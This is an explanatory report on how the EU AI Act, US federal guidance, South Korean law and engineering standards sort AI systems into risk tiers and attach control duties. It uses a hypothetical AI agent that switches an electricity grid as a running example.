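# Risk-tiered control requirements for AI systems in critical domains

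## What risk tiers are and which uses of AI count as critical

A risk tier is a class of AI systems, or of uses of AI, that carries a fixed set of obligations because of the harm it could do. Lawmakers and standards bodies sort AI into tiers so that a medical device requires more paperwork than a chatbot. Many of the obligations in the upper tiers are control requirements, which are duties to have a technical or organisational safeguard in place and to show that it works.

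The same language model can draft emails or operate an electrical substation. A badly drafted email wastes a few minutes, but a badly chosen switching command can leave a district without power or energise a cable that a repair crew is holding. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, drafting emails attracts almost no duties, while running the substation can bring in the Act's strictest rules for permitted systems. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Risk levels* that the large majority of AI applications face minimal rules or none, including spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games.

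### The vocabulary of risk, with an invented example

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that manages switching in a city's electricity network. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. Switching means opening and closing circuit breakers and other switches, for instance to route power around a fault, to relieve an overloaded cable, or to make a stretch of line dead so that people can work on it. The agent proposes 500 switching actions a day, and 0.5% of them are unsafe: carrying them out could injure someone, damage equipment or cut off customers. On average that makes

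500 × 0.005 = 2.5 unsafe proposals a day,

or a little over 900 a year. A tool that sorted email with 99.5% accuracy would be a good one. In a control room the same figure means that something has to stand between the agent and the breakers.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the live conductor or the loss of supply to a hospital. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Exposure is the extent to which people or property are in the way of the hazard. An order to energise a line under repair is wrong at any hour, but exposure is lower at night, when there may be no crew on the line. The AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The wording is close to that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards committees follow when they write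 about safety, and which counts exposure as part of the probability. The 2.5 unsafe proposals a day are one part of the likelihood, so they don't measure risk on their own. The rest depends on what the agent is switching and who is nearby.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten unsafe proposals, one would still get through every four days. Whether a network operator could accept that rate depends on severity and exposure, which is why some standards attach numerical targets to their tiers.

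Three legal terms determine each party's obligations. The provider, here the software company, develops a system or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, here the network operator, uses the system under its own authority. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. Under the European Commission's text, evidence of the intended purpose includes the instructions for use, technical documentation, promotional statements, and sales materials such as brochures. The tests that decide a system's tier depend heavily on this definition, so a provider has some influence over its system's tier through what it writes about the product.

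### Five kinds of control

Five kinds of safeguard are the main subject here:

- Error correction detects the system's own wrong proposals and then repairs them, discards them or takes the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm.
- Security controls keep attackers from steering the agent, or from reaching the breakers through it.
- Limits on harmful output aim at output invariance, so that a prohibited command stays prohibited whatever the wording, language, user or context of the request.
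- Human confirmation holds back a delegated action, such as opening a breaker on the operator's behalf, until a person has approved it.
- Continuous auditing checks repeatedly, during use, whether the system and its safeguards still meet their requirements.

These controls relate to the 2.5 figure in different ways. Error correction and human confirmation reduce the number of unsafe proposals that reach the network. Security controls matter because the 0.5% rate applies to ordinary days, and an attacker who can feed the agent false readings may push it far higher. Output limits block particular commands altogether. Through auditing, the operator can check whether the rate is still 0.5% after a software update or a change in the network.

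### From aircraft software to the AI Act

Engineers graded software by the harm its failure could cause long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In civil aviation, the main document is DO-178, from the US standards body RTCA. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. Software whose failure could bring the aircraft down is level A, and software whose failure would have no effect on safety is level E. The level determines how many objectives developers must meet. In the 2011 edition, DO-178C, there are 71 at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Flight control software therefore needs very different evidence from seat-back entertainment software, even if the same programmers write both in the same language.

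IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s, applies the same idea across industry. It covers electronic safety functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and has four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical limit on how often the function may fail. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) quotes the professional body IEEE, which summed up the principle in a comment to the US government: as the integrity level increases, "so too does the intensity and rigor" of verification and validation.

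The European Commission introduced risk tiers into general AI law with its 2021 proposal, which separated unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Act that the EU published in July 2024 kept this scheme. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but must meet the strictest requirements. The third covers limited-risk systems, which are mainly subject to transparency requirements. All other systems fall into the last level, minimal or no risk.

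Under the engineering standards that preceded the Act, an aircraft manufacturer assigns a software level after analysing the hazards of one aircraft. The EU legislators instead listed products and uses in advance, and a system's tier depends mostly on whether it falls under an entry. Lists take less work to apply and are more predictable, since a company can read them before it builds anything, but they are coarser than case-by-case analysis and can go out of date. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* notes that the EU can partly remedy this by updating the annexes that list high-risk systems, a flexibility that the list of banned practices lacks.

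### Tiers by use and tiers by capability

Some rules classify AI models by capability, regardless of how they are used. When NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public about AI accountability, many commenters wanted extra scrutiny for systems that affect safety or rights. Others wanted it for highly capable models, and their proposals ranged from certification before release to confidential disclosures to government. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied the capability approach by requiring developers of certain very powerful models to report to the federal government.

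The AI Act contains both kinds of tier. It regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots. If its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, its developer has additional duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

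Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If the switching agent runs on a leading language model, the model's developer has duties for the model, and the company that sells the agent has separate duties for the agent. Capability is a poor guide to what can go wrong in a substation, because a modest model that controls the breakers can black out a district, while a far stronger one that only returns text to a clerk cannot do so by itself. The case for capability tiers rests on dangers that a model poses in almost any use, such as help with making weapons. The control requirements covered in this report belong to tiers set by use.

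### Three lists of what is critical

"Critical" has no single legal meaning. Three lists cover most of what people mean by it, and they overlap less than one might expect. The first is Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which names eight areas of high-risk use and was not changed by the EU's 2026 amendment. The table condenses the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

| Area | Uses on the list |
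| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Admission, grading, placement, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, monitoring performance |
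| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, handling of emergency calls, triage of emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of becoming a victim or an offender, profiling |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment of travellers, asylum and visa applications, identification |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges with facts and law, influencing votes |

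Of these areas, only critical infrastructure and the part of essential services that deals with emergencies are mainly about physical danger. The rest are mainly about rights and life chances. Medical care has no area of its own because most medical AI counts as high-risk under Annex I, which lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. The Commission's examples include AI in a surgical robot.

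Even within a single control room, the list covers only some AI systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying its draft guidelines, excludes an AI system that forecasts energy demand from the high-risk class but includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. The distinction depends on whether the system legally counts as a safety component, which is roughly a part that protects people or property or whose failure would endanger them.

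The US list of critical infrastructure is much broader and serves a different purpose. A 2001 statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. NIST's *critical infrastructure sectors* lists the 16 sectors the government works with: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear facilities, transport, and water. Belonging to a sector creates no AI duties; the government uses the sectors to organise largely voluntary partnerships with the companies that own most of the infrastructure.

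American experience with this definition is a warning against tiering AI by sector. Around 2004, the Department of Homeland Security began asking states to nominate critical assets for a national database. According to the Congressional Research Service, the database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks. Officials later built a shorter priority list based on estimated consequences, such as deaths, economic loss and the length of mass evacuations. By May 2021 it held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. Even then, some states lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure, and users of the list told government auditors that it was of little use. The energy sector, for example, includes both a substation's protection system and the program that writes the operator's newsletter. To be workable, tiers have to be based on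 what each system does and what happens if it fails.

Government decisions about individuals make up the third list, which cuts across several areas of Annex III. It includes:

- granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming public benefits
- judging the reliability of evidence, or the risk that someone will offend again
- examining asylum, visa and residence applications
- helping a court to apply the law to a case

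A wrong output in these uses can deprive a person of an income, a residence permit or their liberty, even though no equipment fails and nobody is physically injured. The harm is also harder to notice than a blackout, because someone whose claim an AI system scored too low may never find out why. The European Commission gives this as a reason for having the law, because it is difficult to tell whether a system treated a person unfairly when nobody can establish why it reached its decision. US guidance on the government's own use of AI has a comparable class called high-impact AI, and South Korean law uses the same name with its own definition.

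### What binds at the end of 2026

Much of the AI Act already applies, but the core requirements for high-risk systems do not. Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026. Most other provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, and the high-risk requirements should have started on the same day for the uses in Annex III. With the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, legislators postponed them:

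- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as the control of an electricity network
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

The legislators' reasons were that the technical standards, which tell a provider in detail how to comply, were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. The European Parliament's account supports the claim about the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

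A system already on the market before the relevant date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the European Union's explanation of this rule, lawfully selling one unit before the deadline is enough to let further units of the same type and model go on sale without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold a single copy of the switching agent in November 2027 could thus still sell that design in 2029. In practice, the exemption may help providers of AI agents less, since replacing the underlying language model would arguably be a significant design change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

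The best-known US guidance on AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. An American network operator can legally ignore NIST's AI framework; the operator's binding duties come mainly from the rules of its sector. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for "AI" in new documents, but the order did not change the statutory definition of AI (law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

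## How a system is assigned to a tier

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider classifies its own system, and national authorities may check the result later. The provider works through a chain of questions:

1. *Is it an AI system?* The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A conventional protection relay, which trips a breaker when the current passes a set value, only follows rules that engineers wrote, so it falls outside.
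2. *Does it do something that Article 5 bans?* None of the nine bans concerns the control of an electricity network.
3. *Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?* Article 6(1) makes many such systems high-risk.
4. *Does Annex III list its use?* Article 6(2) makes the listed uses high-risk.
5. *If Annex III lists the use, does an exemption apply?* Article 6(3) contains four, and none of them is open to a system that profiles people.

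A system that meets none of the criteria checked during classification isn't high-risk, but it may still have transparency duties, for instance if it chats with the public.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale. AI that reads X-rays usually meets both conditions, because EU medical device law requires outside assessment of most diagnostic software. In July 2026 an EU regulation narrowed the second condition, so that an assessment no longer counts if a product needs it only because of, for example, radio interference that is harmless to health. The same regulation lets manufacturers certify their own compliance where the product law gives them that option, even if the product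 contains high-risk AI. This is hard to reconcile with a condition that requires outside assessment, and the option to self-certify doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk class. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission reads the condition broadly enough to capture more AI in regulated products than companies may have expected.

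The hypothetical switching agent is control-room software and not a product under these laws, so its tier depends on the exact wording of the entries in Annex III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes, for example, that the biometrics entry covers identifying people without their active participation but not a door sensor that people use knowingly. It also covers recognising emotions but not detecting pain or fatigue. The electricity entry covers only AI that the provider intends as a safety component in managing and operating the supply.

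### What counts as a safety component

Under the definition in Article 3(14) that the European Union enacted in July 2026, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property. Both criteria were already in the 2024 text. The legislators added the explanation of "safety function" because they thought that providers couldn't tell from the old wording whether it covered them.

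Under Recital 7, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, AI has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Being built into a regulated product does not by itself give AI a safety function. The new Article 6(1a) makes this binding by excluding systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of the listed functions. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". The provider of an optimisation tool therefore has to work out what would happen if the tool failed before relying on the exclusion.

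The three provisions aren't fully consistent. Article 3(14) mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A fault in a tool that minimises energy losses might burn out unattended transformers without hurting anyone. The definition in Article 3(14) seems to include such a tool, Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it, and Article 6(1b) doesn't clearly reverse that exclusion.

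Recital 55 of the original Act, which the 2026 amendment did not change, creates a second difficulty. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and the control of fire alarms in data centres. The European Commission repeats the fire-alarm example in its draft guidance and adds that such a system cannot qualify for an Article 6(3) exemption. The description fits a fire alarm well, since a data centre can run without one, but it fits software that operates the breakers badly.

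### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) is for systems that Annex III lists but that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A provider can rely on it if the system does one of these things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
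- it prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers

A tool that a benefits office uses to sort the documents attached to claims by type is a good candidate for exemption. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports similar examples from the Commission, such as classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, provided that the tool doesn't assess the individual case.

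Suppose the office's tool also marks claimants who seem likely to misstate their income. That is profiling, which in EU data protection law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if the mark is only a note in a file that an official will read in full.

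A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept the registration duty in 2026 but reduced the information required. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke expect the exemption to be narrower than many providers anticipate.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

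The 2024 Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with practical examples. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. In June, Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* (2026) reported no formal timeline for adoption. The compliance software vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

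Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects. The draft is a weaker guide for safety components because the Commission published it about seven weeks before the legislators adopted the new definition and the two override paragraphs.

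### The network tool in three versions

**A demand forecaster.** The first version only predicts tomorrow's electricity demand. The Commission's draft examples put demand forecasting outside the high-risk class. The 2026 wording supports that result, because a forecast helps the operator plan efficiently and a poor one mostly costs money. The answer could change if the provider's brochure promised that the tool "prevents dangerous overloads", because that describes a safety function. It could also change if the tool fed its forecast straight into a program that disconnects districts when supply looks short, because a bad forecast could then cut off people who depend on powered medical equipment.

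The second version proposes switching sequences, and a control engineer decides whether to carry them out. If its provider sells it as a way to keep repair crews safe, it has a safety function and is fairly easy to classify. If the provider sells it as a way to reduce energy losses, its classification depends on whether its failure would endanger people. A wrong proposal harms nobody unless the engineer accepts it, and neither Article 3(14) nor Article 6(1b) settles whether the provider may rely on the engineer to catch the mistake. The Commission's draft examples suggest not, since they class a grid anomaly detector as high-risk even though it also only supports decisions. The provider might still claim that the tool merely prepares a decision, but that claim looks weak because the tool outputs a specific list of breakers to open and close.

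**An agent that switches.** The third version sends commands to the breakers itself. Its failure could energise a cable that people are holding, so Article 6(1b) appears to cover it however it is marketed. The best counterargument is that recital 55 describes safety components as ones the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An operator that has handed its switching to the agent does need it, so on a literal reading the agent would be an operating component, not a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway" into the high-risk class, which may encourage some providers to try this argument. But the argument would leave the most dangerous version with the fewest duties. A recital also can't override an article, and neither the definition nor Article 6(1b) contains this limitation. The agent is therefore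 very probably high-risk. This is consistent with the draft guidelines, which, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

Requiring the agent to wait for human confirmation would make it similar to the adviser, but it would probably stay in the high-risk class, since nothing in Article 6 moves a safety component down a tier because a person approves its commands. The error rate does not affect the tier either, so an agent with 0.005% unsafe proposals would be in the same tier as one with 0.5%.

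### The tests in the United States and South Korea

Each US federal agency decides whether its own uses of AI are high-impact. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies, set out the test in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to services such as housing, credit and employment, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as safety-critical functions of electrical grids. An agency's chief AI officer can rebut the presumption in writing.

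The test doesn't apply to a private network operator, but it would apply to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest. If Bonneville used the switching agent, the presumption would apply. It usually wouldn't apply to the forecaster, because a forecast is one input among many. For the adviser, the result depends on whether its output is the "principal basis" for what engineers do. If they accept nearly every proposal after a glance, it is, even though they hold the formal authority. The US test suits this case better than the European one because it is based on the role the output actually plays, but this also means the tier can change as engineers come to trust the tool, even if nobody changes the software.

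High-impact uses must meet seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight suited to the risk
- a way for affected people to seek review or appeal
- feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements. A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. Such waivers are unusual. Under the EU Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system cannot ask to skip human oversight because it obstructs operations.

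Agencies' published AI inventories give a rough idea of how many uses are high-impact. The consolidated inventory for 2024, as first published that December, listed 1,757 uses, of which agencies had marked 227 (13%) as affecting rights or safety. That category comes from OMB's previous memorandum, so the figure only approximates the number of high-impact uses. Agencies also classify their own systems, and any high-impact use they miss lowers the count.

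South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies an AI system as high-impact if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas include energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, student assessment, and government decisions about public services. The government can add others by decree.

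All three versions of the network tool fall under energy supply, so their classification depends on the second half of the definition. The agent clearly qualifies, the adviser probably does, and the forecaster probably doesn't. Korean companies must assess whether a product qualifies before they offer it, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm their answer. A European provider can consult the Commission's service desk or its national authority, but the Act has no equivalent procedure for confirming a system's tier.

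### Scoring instead of matching

Another way to assign a tier is to grade several factors and combine the grades. The best-established example is ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers take one hazardous event at a time, such as unintended braking on a motorway, and grade it three times. Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may well not survive. Exposure runs from E1, a very rare situation, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. (Each scale also has a zero grade for events that need no safety level.)

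The combination gives a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The full table follows a simple sum of the three numbers:

7 = A, 8 = B, 9 = C, 10 = D, and anything lower = QM.

For the gravest severity, S3, it works out as follows.

| Exposure | C1, easy to avoid | C2, usually avoidable | C3, hard to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
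| E1, very rare | QM | QM | A |
| E2, under 1% of the time | QM | A | B |
| E3, 1–10% of the time | A | B | C |
| E4, over 10% of the time | B | C | D |

The standard doesn't cover electricity networks, but its method is easy to apply to them. Suppose the switching agent energises a line while a crew is working on it. The injury could be fatal, so severity is S3. If crews are on the lines 5% of the time, exposure is E3. The crew could hardly get out of the way, so controllability is C3. The sum is 9, which gives level C. In a season of heavy maintenance, with crews out 15% of the time, the same agent would reach level D.

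One could treat the engineer's check on the adviser as a form of controllability. An engineer who caught 95% of the dangerous proposals would bring C3 down to C2 and the level down to B. So a human check can lower the tier here, which the EU test doesn't provide for. The weakness is that the tier depends on someone's estimate of how many dangerous proposals the engineer catches. If the true figure were 85%, the adviser would belong one level higher.

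Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply scoring to AI agents that an organisation builds for itself. The user of their framework grades an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- how it acts: autonomy, scope of its decisions, how closely its actions are chained together, and authority to act
- what it can affect: number of systems within reach, scale of possible harm, reversibility, and control over other agents
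- what it holds: memory, sensitivity of its data, risk from combining data, and paths by which data can leave

The user also picks one of five autonomy levels. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the top tier. The recommended controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators. Those for the middle tier include a kill switch and limits on behaviour, and those for the lowest tier include documentation and logs.

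Under ARC, a single score of 3 puts a system in the top tier, so that low scores elsewhere don't offset one serious danger. The sample decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but lands in the top tier because it handles regulated data. The average of the twelve scores is meant to separate the low tier from the middle one, but it can't do so under the stated rules. The low tier requires every score to be 1, and any agent with a 2 but no 3 is already in the middle tier. The tier therefore depends only on the worst score, which is a defensible method but cruder than the twelve graded dimensions suggest. Of the seven sample agents, four reach the top tier, three the middle and none the lowest.

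For the network tool, the worst-score rule can put the forecaster in the same tier as the agent. The agent's authority to act, the scale of possible harm and the irreversibility of its actions are each enough to put it in the top tier. The forecaster has no authority to act. If its only input is substation totals, it scores a 2 for internal data and is in the middle tier. If it reads household smart meters, whose data are subject to privacy law, it scores a 3 and is also in the top tier. A forecaster that leaks data is a real problem, but it calls for different controls from an agent that can electrocute someone, and a single tier number doesn't show the difference.

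Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same agent differently, and their own examples illustrate the problem. Under the rubric, "full transaction execution authority" scores 3. The sample transaction agent typically executes purchases and payments, yet it gets a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory tools. A 3 would have moved it from the middle tier to the top. They also discuss whether the method is too strict, citing the NHS's use of ambient voice technology as an example of a high-risk tool that proved valuable. They respond that early flagging encourages developers to build safeguards in time. That is plausible, but they tested the framework on invented profiles, so there is no evidence yet on whether it identifies the agents that go on to cause harm.

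### How often the answer is unclear

The most informative study of real systems, published by the German initiative appliedAI in 2023, used the draft AI Act to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and the remaining 40% were unclear. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5–15% across the whole market. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

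In a study by Marc Hauer, Tobias Krafft and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers together classified AI products and projects from a German national database under the 2021 proposal. About 30% would have come under the Act's specific rules. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied, and they cautioned that the database was not representative.

Both studies predate the final Article 6(3), the Commission's draft examples and the 2026 definition of a safety component, all of which should have reduced the share of unclear cases. Some probably remain, since the adviser on switching is still hard to assign to a tier. A better test of consistency would be to give the same product files to several compliance teams and count how often they choose the same tier.

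### When the purpose is vague or changes

Providers write the description of a system's intended purpose, so a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties is tempted to describe a safety tool as an efficiency tool. The Act partly guards against this. The failure branch of the safety-component definition depends on what a malfunction would do, which careful wording can't change. The authorities can also re-examine a system that its provider has classed as exempt, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

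Oversight is weakest when a provider decides that Annex III doesn't cover its system. Providers must document and register systems that Annex III covers but Article 6(3) exempts. But a provider that concludes its tool for advising on switching isn't a safety component will see no duty to do either, so an authority might first learn of the tool after an accident.

General-purpose agents raise a different problem, because their providers may have no particular use in mind. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses is deemed to intend those uses too, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the marketing suggests they are allowed. For example, an agent advertised for "any operational workflow", with a customer story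 about a power company, would be high-risk even if its terms forbid use in critical infrastructure. This reading is sensible, though a court may find it hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the use the provider specifies. It also gives providers of general-purpose agents a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses throughout their materials, regardless of how customers then use the agents.

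Deployers can also change a system's use after the sale, so Article 25 sets out when the provider's duties move to someone else. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

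If the network operator buys a general office agent whose maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and connects it to the breakers, the operator becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. Before using it, the operator must carry out the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment that a software company would otherwise have done. If the operator instead bought the adviser, which is already classed as high-risk, and wrote a short script to forward its proposals to the breakers, that would probably count as a substantial modification and also make the operator the provider.

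The new provider may know very little about the system it is now responsible for. The European Union addressed this in 2026 by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company whose product a customer has misused, but it leaves the operator in the first case without help under this paragraph, even though that operator needs it most. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed. It is not obvious how the two paragraphs interact when the supplier has forbidden the use.

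Federal agencies in the United States avoid part of this difficulty because M-25-21 bases the tier on the agency's actual use rather than the vendor's description. If Bonneville connected an office agent to its breakers, that use would immediately be high-impact. Under ARC, users should likewise reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or context change, and a group of cooperating agents gets the highest tier of any member. Both approaches depend on somebody in the organisation noticing the change. An engineer may need only an afternoon to write a script that forwards proposals to a breaker, and may not think of it as a change of purpose.

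## How the tiers are justified

The demand forecaster and the switching agent could run on the same language model, yet the agent's provider will have far more to do before selling it. Lawmakers and engineers justify that difference by appealing to expected harm, the legal principle of proportionality, the engineering rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and rights that nobody may trade for benefits. All four support having tiers of some sort, but they lead to different boundaries.

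### Expected harm and proportionality

One way to justify the tiers is by expected harm, which is the likelihood of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms. On this view, a system belongs in a higher tier when the extra duties would prevent more harm than they cost. Suppose the high-risk duties cost €30,000 per system and halve the harm that the system causes. The harm prevented exceeds the cost once the expected harm over the system's life is more than €60,000. If the duties prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be €300,000.

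So the boundary depends on both how dangerous the system is and how well the controls work. This is awkward for EU legislators, who had to choose the high-risk uses years before anyone could measure how much harm the duties prevent. The argument also doesn't justify putting a dangerous system under controls that don't make it safer.

Under the principle of proportionality, EU legislators may impose a measure only if it is suitable for its aim, no lighter measure would achieve the aim equally well, and its burden is not excessive for what it achieves. The boundary between tiers therefore falls where lighter rules stop being enough. If the forecaster is wrong, the operator can complain to the supplier or switch to another one. But compensation is a poor remedy if the agent electrocutes a line worker, which is a reason to impose duties in advance. Proportionality applies to each duty separately,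 so it can also justify a small set of duties for everyone. One commenter proposed a "baseline plus" scheme to NTIA, with common assurance practices for all AI and additional obligations for riskier uses.

In practice, proportionality rarely determines exactly where one tier ends and the next begins. The EU's Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion in complex fields and normally overturns a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The Court would probably uphold a list of seven or nine areas of high-risk use as readily as the existing list of eight.

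### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, later set rough limits on where this rule applies. It normally regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

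In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann matches the Act's tiers to three regions of risk. Banned practices fall in the intolerable region, high-risk systems in the middle region, and the lower tiers in the broadly acceptable region. On his reading, a provider of a high-risk system must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, and must not sell the system if the residual risk is still unacceptable.

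The comparison is helpful, but it makes the Act look more like ALARP than it is. HSE's regions depend on the level of risk, while the Act's tiers depend mostly on the type of use. A switching agent with excellent safeguards might reach the broadly acceptable region but would still be high-risk under the Act. Article 9(5) also differs from ALARP by requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, without mentioning gross disproportion. Other parts of Article 9 soften this duty, for example by covering only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information. How much cost counts is therefore a matter of interpretation.

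Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined the Commission's original draft, which required risk reduction "as far as possible". EU law already used that phrase for medical devices, and its history there suggests what a strict interpretation would do. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The European edition of the standard then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing costs but in a separate document.

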